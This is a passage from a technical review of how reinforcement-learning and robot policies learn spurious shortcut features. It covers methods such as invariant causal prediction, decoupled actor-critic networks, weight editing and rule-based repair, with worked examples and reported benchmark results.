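A single training environment may not be enough to show which features are irrelevant, so *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) compares several. A block MDP is a family of environments with the same hidden states, actions, transitions and rewards. Each environment $e$ has its own function $q_e$ that maps states to observations, and no observation can come from two different states. An encoder can therefore recover the hidden state from any observation, and the problem is to learn that encoder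 from a few environments.

The method builds on invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016. If a set of variables causes an outcome, the relationship between them should stay the same when something else in the environment changes, whereas a mere correlation may not. In reinforcement learning, the agent needs the variables that affect later rewards as well as the immediate one. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the immediate reward, but their velocities determine the next position and angle. The algorithm therefore looks for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, until it finds no new variables.

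In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a CartPole agent a slightly noisy version of the true state and a noiseless copy multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. A simplified calculation shows why the training environments have to differ. Suppose the agent only has to estimate a state $s$ with variance 1 from $x=s+\varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 0.01, and from the copy $z=ks$. The least-squares weights and errors are:

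| Training | Weight on noisy state | Weight on copy | Training error | Error when $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $k=1$ and $k=2$, data combined | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.0091 | 0.0136 |
| Copy left out | 0.99 | none | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If $k=1$ in every training environment, the copy is the better signal, and no amount of extra data from those environments would reveal the problem. If $k$ differs between the two environments, the best weight on the copy is 1 in one and 1/2 in the other, while the best weight on the noisy state, when it is used alone, is 0.99 in both. A method that requires the same weights to be best in every environment must therefore leave out the copy.

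Combining the data removes most of the error in this linear example. A neural network can fail in more ways, because it can infer $k$ by comparing the two inputs and learn a different rule for each environment. The observation in the experiment also included an environment label, which made this even easier. That may be why SAC trained on the combined data still generalised much worse than the method of Zhang and colleagues.

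For images, one encoder learns what the environments share, and others learn what is specific to each. A classifier is trained to identify the environment from the shared encoder's output, while the shared encoder is trained to prevent this. With two background colours in training and two new ones in testing, this method predicted a simulated robot's movements with less error than training on one colour or on the combined data. Only the CartPole experiment measured how well a reinforcement-learning policy performed.

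The number of environments matters less than whether the misleading feature changes between them. A thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end count as one environment for this purpose. The guarantees also assume that the differences between environments are irrelevant to reward, so the designer has to know that they are. The running time of a search over named variables also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

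### Value estimates and level-specific features

In PPO and similar algorithms, the actor and the reward-predicting critic often share an encoder. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that this sharing encourages spurious features.

They illustrate this with two levels of the platform game Ninja. The opening screens show the same arrangement of objects, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the opening screens have values of about 7.9 and 6.1. The end of the level isn't visible from the start, so the critic can predict these values only by memorising something specific to each level, such as the background.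 If the actor uses the same encoder, it receives this information too.

Raileanu and Fergus found supporting evidence by training PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents trained on more levels did better on new levels but predicted values less accurately.

Simply giving the actor its own network had failed in earlier work because the actor's training signal is too noisy to produce good features. In their method, DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore train the actor's network to also predict each action's advantage. Moving right has about the same advantage in both Ninja levels. A second version, IDAAC, adds a network that predicts which of two screens from one episode came first, based on their encodings. The actor's encoder learns to make this prediction impossible, which should remove cues like the timer in Sonic.

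They tested both on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes Ninja and CoinRun, with 200 training levels per game. The scores below are scaled so that PPO's score is 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC (image augmentation) | 119 | 140 |
| PPG (an earlier way to separate actor and critic training) | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG did best on the training levels, while DAAC and IDAAC did best on the new ones. Almost all the improvement came from separating the networks and predicting the advantage. Hiding the order of the screens added less than two points, well within the variation between runs. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the order won't help in every task, and it could hurt performance where the right action depends on how much time has passed.

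To measure the effect of backgrounds directly, Raileanu and Fergus also took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten versions of each with different backgrounds, and compared the networks' responses in Ninja, Jumper and Climber. The actor's features changed less in DAAC and IDAAC than in PPO and PPG trained on the same number of levels, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. They point out that some Procgen actions are interchangeable, which makes this second measure unreliable. Even so, the test does not show that the policy's choices depend less on the background.

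### What separate actors and critics encode

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measures what the separated encoders retain. Its measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how each encoder in a PPO agent trained on Procgen differs from a shared one.

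| Information in the encoding | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two encodings came from successive states | −96% | +324% |

The actor retained less information about the level and the critic retained more, as Raileanu and Fergus's argument predicts. The actor also encoded more about value than the shared encoder did. Garcin and colleagues explain that information about value harms generalisation only when it is specific to particular levels.

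They also prove that the gap between the return on training levels and the expected return on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A;L)$ is the actor's information about the level, and $D$ is twice the largest possible size of a state's value. A 20% reduction in that information lowers this limit by about 11%, since $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$. The actual gap may be far below the limit and needn't shrink by the same amount.

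An ideal actor's decisions may still reveal something about the level. In one of the paper's examples, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It needs to know only whether the current part is defective, but if one level has unusually many defective parts, frequent rejections help identify that level. Removing all information about the level would then also remove information the agent needs.

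A policy that encodes little information about the level can still rely on shortcuts. For example, if the coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, a policy that runs right can ignore the coin without encoding which level it is in.

### Two policies that learn from each other

Two policies trained separately may pick up different accidental cues, so each could help correct the other. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose this approach in *Representation Convergence*. They train two PPO agents from different random starting weights, and each collects its own experience. They add a mutual distillation term to the loss, which penalises each policy when its action probabilities differ from the other's on the same observations.

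In one illustration, policy A always finds coins on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan, so it may learn to follow the colour. Policy B finds coins on either side, whatever the colour. Having A match B's choices discourages A from using the colour.

Their proof concerns the benefit of ignoring appearance. Let $f(s)$ be the image that a rendering function $f$ produces from state $s$. A policy's sensitivity to irrelevant features is

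$$\mathcal R_\pi=\sup_{s,f,f'}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|f(s)),\pi(\cdot|f'(s))\big)$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of actions. If a policy moves up with probability 0.9 against one background and 0.6 against another, and its only other action is to wait, the distance is 0.3. For a policy $\pi$ that training updates to $\tilde\pi$, the expected return over all renderings is at least

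$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C_1D_{\text{train}}-C_2\mathcal R_\pi-C_3\mathcal R_{\tilde\pi}-C$$

where $L_\pi$ is an estimate of the new training return, $D_{\text{train}}$ measures how much the update changed the policy, and the $C$s are constants. Lower sensitivity raises this guaranteed minimum.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The last constant is $2(1-Z)$ times the largest possible return, where $Z$ is the share of all renderings that appear in training. If $Z$ is below one half, the guaranteed minimum return is negative, which is uninformative in a game without negative rewards. The proof also assumes that only the appearance varies, but Procgen levels differ in layout too. Finally, the proof doesn't show that mutual distillation reduces sensitivity. Xie and colleagues present that as a hypothesis.

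Their experiments partly support the hypothesis. With 500 training levels and three runs per game, mutual distillation outperformed PPO on new levels throughout Procgen, most clearly in BigFish, Dodgeball and FruitBot. Its features also stayed more stable than PPO's when they passed the images through random convolutions. However, some of the benefit may have come from each policy learning indirectly from the other's experience, rather than from the removal of irrelevant features.

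In the illustration, the correction works because B's experience breaks the link with colour. But in the experiments, both agents played the same set of levels. If the coin were at the end of every level, both could learn to run right and would agree perfectly.

### Features that matter when they change

If an encoder ignores a feature, a policy that relies on the encoder can't respond when that feature becomes important. Zhang and colleagues say that a representation DBC learns for walking should also work for running, but not for picking up objects, because the encoder would ignore the objects. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding such information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

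Huang and colleagues raise the related case of a robot whose arm changes length. The task stays the same but the best movements differ, so a policy that behaves identically at both lengths will be wrong for at least one. How far this objection applies depends on the method and the training data. An ideal bisimulation representation keeps arm length if it varies in training, because length affects what happens next. If every training arm is the same length, nothing in the data requires the encoder to represent length. An encoder trained to remove information about which environment it is in could discard arm length even when it varies, if the designer wrongly treats the environments as equivalent.

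Their alternative, SGFD, keeps the features and tries to remove the correlations between them. It trains a classifier to recognise which environment an image came from, then uses a saliency map to find the encoded features the classifier relies on, which are probably the ones that change between environments. SGFD then weights the training examples to make those features as independent as possible of the others. To detect nonlinear relationships, it compares random cosine functions of the features.

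Suppose a robot has lifted ten objects: four heavy ones from low places, four light ones from high places, one heavy one from a high place, and one light one from a low place. A policy trained on these examples could learn to set its force by height. Giving the two rare examples a training weight of 2.5 each and the other eight 0.625 each makes all four combinations count equally, so height no longer predicts whether an object is heavy. If the robot had never lifted a heavy object from a high place, no reweighting could balance the combinations. RSC-SAC tries to construct missing combinations by swapping parts of the state.

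SGFD averaged 786 with changed backgrounds, compared with 608 for DBC. Huang and colleagues report that SGFD also did significantly better than earlier methods when relevant features changed, including the robots' physical settings. This supports preserving a feature whose effect on the best action may vary, though SGFD still needs training environments that differ in that feature.

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to tell whether an encoder has discarded too much. They divide an agent into an encoder $\rho_0$ and a decision policy $\pi_0$ that acts on the encoding, and split the agent's lost return into two parts:

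$$R^{\text{rec}}=\max_{\rho,\pi}V(\rho,\pi)-\max_\pi V(\rho_0,\pi)$$

$$R^{\text{dec}}=\max_\pi V(\rho_0,\pi)-V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

Recognition regret is the loss that remains even if the agent makes the best possible decisions based on this encoding. Decision regret is the additional loss from the decisions it actually makes.

In their worked example, an agent moves between three states, only one of which gives a reward, and the best possible return is 4.263. An encoder that replaces its answer with a random guess 10% of the time lowers the best achievable return to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

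An encoding that omits necessary features tends to have high recognition regret in new environments, and no decision rule can recover the missing information. An encoding that keeps irrelevant features as well as the necessary ones can have low recognition regret but high decision regret, because the policy may treat equivalent situations as different. Hüyük and colleagues demonstrate both failures in mazes and in Pong. Measuring exactly how much regret comes from each source requires finding the best decision policy for a fixed encoder, which is difficult in a large game. If a newly trained decision policy does badly, the encoder may lack information, or the training may have failed.

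If a Pong encoder keeps only the opponent's paddle, the policy can't locate the ball when the paddle is frozen, and the loss is mostly recognition regret. If the encoder keeps the ball and the paddle but the policy still follows the paddle, the loss is mostly decision regret. In that case, the policy has the information it needs but has to learn to use it.

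## Repairing a policy that has already been trained

Most of the experiments described so far trained new policies under better conditions. Repairing an existing policy is useful when it was expensive to train or has abilities worth keeping. Researchers can continue training it in a changed environment, retrain only part of its network, or edit its decision rule directly.

### Why continued training may change little

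Further training in the same environment does little to correct a policy that already scores well. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle and following the ball lead to nearly the same moves, so the rewards hardly favour one rule over the other. Correcting a policy that follows the paddle requires changing the game so that this rule loses points.

Even then, a confident policy may learn slowly. Take a policy with two actions, where the wrong one earns 0 and the right one earns 1. If $\theta$ is the policy's preference for the wrong action, it picks that action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its expected return is $J=1-p$, and the gradient is

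$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=-p(1-p)$$

When a policy takes the wrong action with probability $p=0.5$, the gradient has size 0.25. At $p=0.99$ it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, because the policy almost never samples the right action and so rarely receives its higher reward.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a related problem. Agents learned to walk around lava, and then the lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route across it. (The paper calls this route a "shortcut", but does not mean a spurious feature.) Agents using three different exploration methods did not consistently find the new route, because the old one still worked and nothing forced them to look for another.

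One response is to design the changes around a particular policy's weaknesses. *EnvHarness* (2026) proposes building the new environment $E'$ by wrapping the original environment $E$ in a series of modifications:

$$E'=(w_k\circ w_{k-1}\circ\cdots\circ w_1)(E)$$

The method chooses each modification $w_i$ based on the task and the policy's observed behaviour, without inspecting the policy's weights. This could make failures common enough for the policy to learn from them.

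But a change that exposes a shortcut may not remove it. In the earlier Pong calculation, the trained policy had a weight of 0.20 on the ball and 0.79 on the paddle. If training continues with the paddle frozen at 0, gradient descent on the squared error changes the paddle's weight in proportion to the average of $(\hat b-b)z$, where $\hat b$ is the estimate of the ball's position $b$, and $z$ is the paddle's position. Since $z$ is always 0, the paddle's weight stays at 0.79, and only the ball's weight improves.

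| Policy | Weight on ball | Weight on paddle | Error, paddle frozen | Error, original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.644 | 0.008 |
| Continued training, paddle frozen | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.038 | 0.614 |
| Continued training, paddle independent of ball | 0.96 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| New policy with weights starting at 0, paddle frozen | 0.96 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

All three retrained policies do equally well with the paddle frozen, but the one in the second row still depends on the paddle as much as before. When the paddle moves again, this policy adds the paddle's position to an estimate that already gives the ball nearly full weight, and the error rises to 0.614. A real network is not linear, so training with a frozen paddle might change its response to the paddle somewhat, but training on an input that never varies provides little information about how the network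 should respond when that input changes.

### Fine-tuning across Atari game modes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new task or new data. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested fine-tuning on the alternative modes built into Atari games. They trained deep Q-networks on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then on another mode for 50 million more.

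They also tried regularising the networks during the first phase with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and a penalty on large weights. The table shows scores in the new mode, averaged over five runs.

| New mode | Old network, no further training | Fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned | New network, 50 million frames | New network, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
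| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 | 5,027 |
| Hero, starting later still | 34 | 93 | 211 | 326 | 324 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 69 | 96 | 68 | 55 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 | 980 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 574 | 583 | 518 | 568 |

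Ordinary fine-tuning beat a new network trained for 50 million frames in seven of the nine modes tested, two of which the table leaves out. But the fine-tuned networks had trained on 100 million frames in total, and fine-tuning looks much less impressive when compared with new networks trained for that long. Its practical advantage is that one initial training run can serve as the starting point for several modes.

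The large gain in Freeway's faster traffic may come from more frequent rewards during training rather than better features. Farebrother and colleagues point out that rewards are very rare in this mode and that the old network already tends to move up. It therefore reaches the other side more often and has more successes to learn from. A new network first has to learn to move up, and after 50 million frames it scored 4.8, slightly below the 5.0 scored by an agent that always repeated the single best action.

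Regularisation helped most in Hero, where it raised the fine-tuned score at level 5 from 497 to 4,105, though results varied widely between runs. It did little for policies that received no further training, which suggests that it mainly made the networks easier to adapt.

These experiments don't test the removal of a known shortcut. The new modes often made the game harder or hid information, and Farebrother and colleagues didn't identify which cues the old networks used. Their comparison also omits how well the fine-tuned networks played the default mode afterwards, so a network could have learned to handle the new traffic while keeping its old rule for the old traffic.

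### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning the network to fix its behaviour in one situation can also make it worse in others it already handles well, because the same weights support many behaviours.

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) measured this effect over several repairs to a goalkeeper agent for the video game EA SPORTS FC 25. After the main training, professional goalkeepers and game testers looked for situations that the agent handled badly. The developers chose three especially difficult ones and trained the agent on them one after another.

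Each repair trained new networks instead of continuing from the old weights. Half of every training batch came from the old agent's stored experience and half from fresh experience of the failed situation. Without this split, batches would contain too little of the new data. If the store held 600,000 old experiences and 20,000 new ones, random sampling would draw only about 3% of a batch from the situation that needed repair.

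The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Original agent | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of main training | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Situation 1 | 28.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Situation 2 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| Situation 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |

Each repair improved the agent's performance in the situation it targeted, with little loss in the main training scenarios. But the first repair almost eliminated the agent's limited success in situation 2, and the third lowered success there from 60.4% to 49.2%. The developers kept a suite of 344 test cases and added a new case whenever testers found another problem, so that they would notice if later training undid an earlier repair.

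A repair took 200,000 training steps and 3 to 6 hours, compared with 600,000 steps and 18 to 24 hours for the main training. These savings make reusing old experience attractive, but the paper doesn't show that spurious features caused the failures. The agent may instead have had too little practice in those situations.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn after long training. One possible cause involves a common type of unit that computes $\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. If training pushes $u$ below zero for every input the network receives, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so further training on those inputs can't reactivate it by changing its own weights.

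The Hero results are consistent with loss of plasticity, in which a trained network becomes less able to learn. In the later-starting mode, ordinary fine-tuned networks averaged 93 points and new networks averaged 326, although the fine-tuned ones had trained for twice as long overall. But the fine-tuned networks may also have kept repeating old behavior that prevented them from finding rewards, leaving them little to learn from. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

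Resetting the weights is one remedy. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, the developers replaced the goalkeeper's policy and value networks with new ones every 100,000 steps during main training, then trained the new networks on stored experience before the agent resumed play. The paper reports that its training schedule, including these resets, improved learning efficiency, but it doesn't measure plasticity separately.

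No published experiment seems to take a policy with a known shortcut, fine-tune it in an altered environment, and compare it with a newly trained policy in both the altered and original environments. The Overcooked experiments by Wang and Liu come fairly close. Their method continued training an existing policy and outperformed policies trained from scratch on varied kitchens. However, it included an imitation stage that the other policies didn't have, and Wang and Liu hadn't shown that the original failures came from a particular spurious cue.

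The tools for a direct comparison exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that training on its altered Atari games is as fast as training on the originals, and training in JAXtari, from Delfosse and colleagues, is faster still. Both papers tested trained policies on altered games without fine-tuning the policies.

### Retraining only the last layer

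A network may already represent the right feature but give it too little weight. In that case, retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a decision, might be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this mainly on image classifiers.

Imagine a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Its earlier layers may detect both the animal's shape and the background. The repair keeps these layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a smaller set of images in which each animal appears equally often on each background. If $h(x)$ is the list of features that the fixed layers compute from image $x$, training chooses new weights $w$ to minimise

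$$\sum_i \ell\big(w^{\top}h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ measures the error. Background no longer predicts the animal, so the new layer has less reason to use it. The paper found that images held out from the original training worked significantly better for this than reused training images.

Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have discarded, and it may not remove the spurious one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical images. It could improve accuracy on the group of images that the classifier handled worst, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

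Applying last-layer retraining to a policy would require a balanced set of situations, such as Pong screens in which the paddle's height doesn't predict the ball's. It would also require training targets for the last layer, and these aren't fixed like a photograph's label, because the value of a move in Pong depends on how the policy plays afterwards. No published study seems to have used this method to remove a shortcut from a reinforcement-learning policy.

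Farebrother and colleagues tried something similar for a different purpose. They took their regularised networks, randomly reinitialised the last layer, and trained the whole network in the new mode. Because the earlier layers could also change, this didn't test whether the features already learned were sufficient.

In Freeway with faster traffic, replacing the last layer before fine-tuning lowered the final score from 25.4 to 4.9, probably in part because the network no longer tended to move up. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole network was consistently better, but their results for the later-starting Hero mode differ. Average scores there were 211 with the whole network, 308 with a new last layer, and 455 when they kept only the three image-processing layers. Replacing the later layers may therefore help in some games, but the evidence comes from only five runs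 with considerable variation.

### Editing the weights

Instead of training the network to ignore a feature, researchers can try to delete the feature from its calculations. The researchers who mapped the features of a CoinRun policy did this for spinning saws. They had found a direction $v$ in a hidden layer's activations that responded to saws, and they removed it with the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

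Multiplying a list of activations by $P$ removes the part along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a layer has two channels and $v=(1,0)$, the activations $(3,1)$ become $(0,1)$. The researchers built this operation into the weights of the next layer, so the edited policy needed no further training.

They tested each version of the policy on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. They also made a separate edit for enemies moving left.

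| Version | Failures from saws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Direction for left-moving enemies removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original policy, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw direction increased the share of levels that ended in a collision with a saw from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable harm to the policy's other abilities. Making the saws invisible increased it to about 32%. The edit caused only about 39% as large an increase because the policy had other ways to detect saws. In the two-channel example, this would happen if the remaining 1 also carried information about the saw.

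The edit for enemies was less selective because it also increased collisions with enemies moving right. Some enemies change direction, which may explain part of this increase.

Both edits removed useful abilities, so they show that researchers can target a feature but not that they can repair a shortcut. Deleting a spurious feature from a trained policy may leave it without a good rule. In the Pong calculation, setting the paddle's weight to zero without further training would leave a weight of 0.20 on the ball and an error of 0.644. Training the remaining weight would reduce the error to 0.038. The CoinRun researchers left open whether editing could improve a policy.

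### Repairing executable rules

Editing is easier if the policy consists of rules that people can read. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores a policy as a knowledge base of rules, facts about objects and goal descriptions. An ordinary program compares the rules with the current situation and chooses the action. A language model proposes changes between rounds of play, but the finished policy chooses actions without it.

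One of their examples is a household robot that reaches a closed cabinet and repeatedly tries to put an object inside. The language model examines the record of the failure and proposes a rule: if the robot is holding the target object and is at the right cabinet, and the cabinet is closed, open it. A program checks that the proposed rule uses known conditions and actions. The system then tests the new knowledge base $K'$ against the old one, $K$, and accepts the change if

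$$M_{\text{focus}}(K')>M_{\text{focus}}(K)\quad\text{and}\quad M_{\text{protect}}(K')\geq M_{\text{protect}}(K)$$

Here $M_{\text{focus}}$ is the success rate in situations like the failed one, and $M_{\text{protect}}$ is the success rate on tasks the policy could already do. The system can also accept a change that leaves $M_{\text{focus}}$ the same but improves another measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions. If a change fails these tests, the system keeps the old knowledge base. The goalkeeper's third repair lowered success in two situations the goalkeeper had already learned, so it would fail the second condition if those situations were protected.

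Cao and colleagues tested Kintsugi on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in which the agent reads descriptions and issues text commands. Kintsugi started with no rules for the tasks.

| Round | Rules added | New ability | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | None | 0 of 134 |
| 1 | 8 | Putting objects in the right place | 41 of 134 |
| 2 | 2 | Examining objects under a lamp | 59 of 134 |
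| 3 | 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling objects | 134 of 134 |

No later round broke an ability gained in an earlier one. The best published method in the comparison solved 94.8% of these games. Kintsugi completed all 100 tasks in TextCraft, a crafting game, compared with 94 for the best earlier method. In WebShop, where the agent searches for products, it succeeded in 52% of sessions, barely above the earlier best of 51%. Cao and colleagues attribute this result to missing product information and search results that are hard to capture in fixed rules.

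The perfect ALFWorld score calls for some caution because the three groups of repairs together cover the same 134 games used for the final score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect scores show complete coverage of the tested games but don't establish broader generalisation.

Another ALFWorld run gives some idea of how much testing this takes. With GPT-4o, a weaker language model than the GPT-5.5 used in the main run, the system proposed ten changes and accepted all of them. Testing them took 1,474 games, or 11 passes through the full set of 134. The first nine changes filled gaps in the knowledge base but solved no games, and the tenth raised the number of games solved from 0 to 134. Cao and colleagues don't give comparable running times.

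The system also depends on people to supply information in advance, such as how to read the game state and which actions are available. GPT-4o failed to build a successful policy until the researchers also described the high-level plans that the program could execute. In robot tasks, Kintsugi chooses among existing movement skills and doesn't learn motor control from scratch.

Delfosse and colleagues describe Kintsugi as a way to repair brittle shortcuts, but the ALFWorld experiment added missing rules to an empty policy rather than removing a misleading rule from a successful one. Readable rules should make removal easier, as they did for the Pong shortcut in SCoBots, although the researchers there trained new agents after deleting the paddle.

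Kintsugi's acceptance test could even block such a repair. If the test situations included only ordinary Pong, deleting a rule that follows the paddle would show no improvement. Adding games with a misleading paddle would reveal the benefit, but the repaired policy might play ordinary Pong slightly worse, as in the calculation, where the error rises from 0.008 to 0.038. If ordinary Pong were a protected task, the system would reject the repair for losing accuracy that depended on the shortcut.

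## Robot policies and language-model agents

In Pong and CoinRun, researchers could identify the misleading object and delete or move it. Larger policies often learn from data that is harder to edit. A robot policy may train on recordings from dozens of sources. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by calling tools such as web search, acts on whatever text its users and tools supply. Both kinds of policy learn shortcuts, and researchers have tried fixes similar to those that worked in games.

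### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

A generalist robot policy is a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke. The two tasks came from different parts of OXE, so the policies had apparently learned to choose the task from the scene's appearance and ignore the instruction.

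These policies learn by imitation, without rewards, so the study applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is good for correlations that are in the training data from the start, such as the coin always being at the end of the level in CoinRun. It is poor for policy confounding, because an imitating policy doesn't collect its own training data.

Xing and colleagues blame low diversity within each OXE sub-dataset and fragmentation between sub-datasets. If one laboratory films a few tasks from one angle and another films different tasks from a different angle, the camera angle reveals which tasks are likely.

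To measure diversity, they used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode, and its instruction, into vectors. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ is

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim D}\big[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\big]}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two random episodes, and $t$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If every episode looks the same, the diversity is 1, the lowest possible value. Disparity, their measure of the separation between sub-datasets, is also the inverse of an average similarity, but $u$ and $v$ come from different sub-datasets.

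The 27 OXE sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The disparity results depended on $t$, which sets how strict the standard of similarity is. Compared with image collections, OXE's sub-datasets were more alike by a loose standard and less alike by a strict one. This makes sense if most of the scenes are indoor tabletops but hardly any two laboratories share the same one. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

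A short derivation connects these properties to shortcuts. Let $u$ now stand for what matters to the task, such as the target object, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as the camera angle. Their normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in each, both in bits. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no objects or angles in common, and object and angle are independent within each. Then

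$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two sub-datasets.

With one object and one angle in each sub-dataset, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$, so the angle determines the object. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C=8$ and $\bar I=1/3$. But $I$ is still 1 bit, because the angle identifies an episode's sub-dataset. Diversity helps because each angle now goes with four objects, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

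Overlap between the sub-datasets also reduces $I$. If each camera films a third object as often as its own, $I$ falls to 0.5 bits and $\bar I$ falls from 1 to 0.4.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why the policies follow the images instead of the instructions. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first gradient step on each feature is proportional to that feature's covariance with the correct action. Doubling the distance between two sub-datasets' images therefore roughly doubles the step towards using the image. OXE's sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, many of which describe similar actions, such as picking up and placing objects.

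### Tests on simulated and physical arms

Xing and colleagues tested this account in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. The bowl's starting position varied between tasks and was stated in each task's instruction. Two sub-datasets each had their own set of bowl positions and range of camera angles, and the tests paired the positions from one with the camera angles from the other.

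Xing and colleagues trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images; MiniVLA, which also receives instructions; and $\pi_0$, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. All three relied less on the shortcut when the range of camera angles in each sub-dataset was widened or the two ranges were moved closer together. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Xing and colleagues deliberately chose camera settings near the point where behaviour changed, so the results don't show how much variety a robot dataset needs in general.

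More variety can also make a policy rely more on the shortcut. When the number of angles rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own angle, MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero, because the policy could use the angle to tell the tasks apart.

For the physical test, $\pi_0$ learned from 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table each time. People then scored videos of the robot's attempts with the cameras swapped. An attempt scored 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

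| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

With the third object, the robot showed no sign of using the shortcut, even though it still had no demonstrations of either bag from the other camera. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels changed behaviour in many others. But with only ten trials per condition, the robot experiment could easily have missed occasional use of the shortcut.

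A network called ZeroNVS used each recorded image to generate a view of the scene as it might have looked from the other camera. These generated views are useful when nobody can collect more demonstrations.

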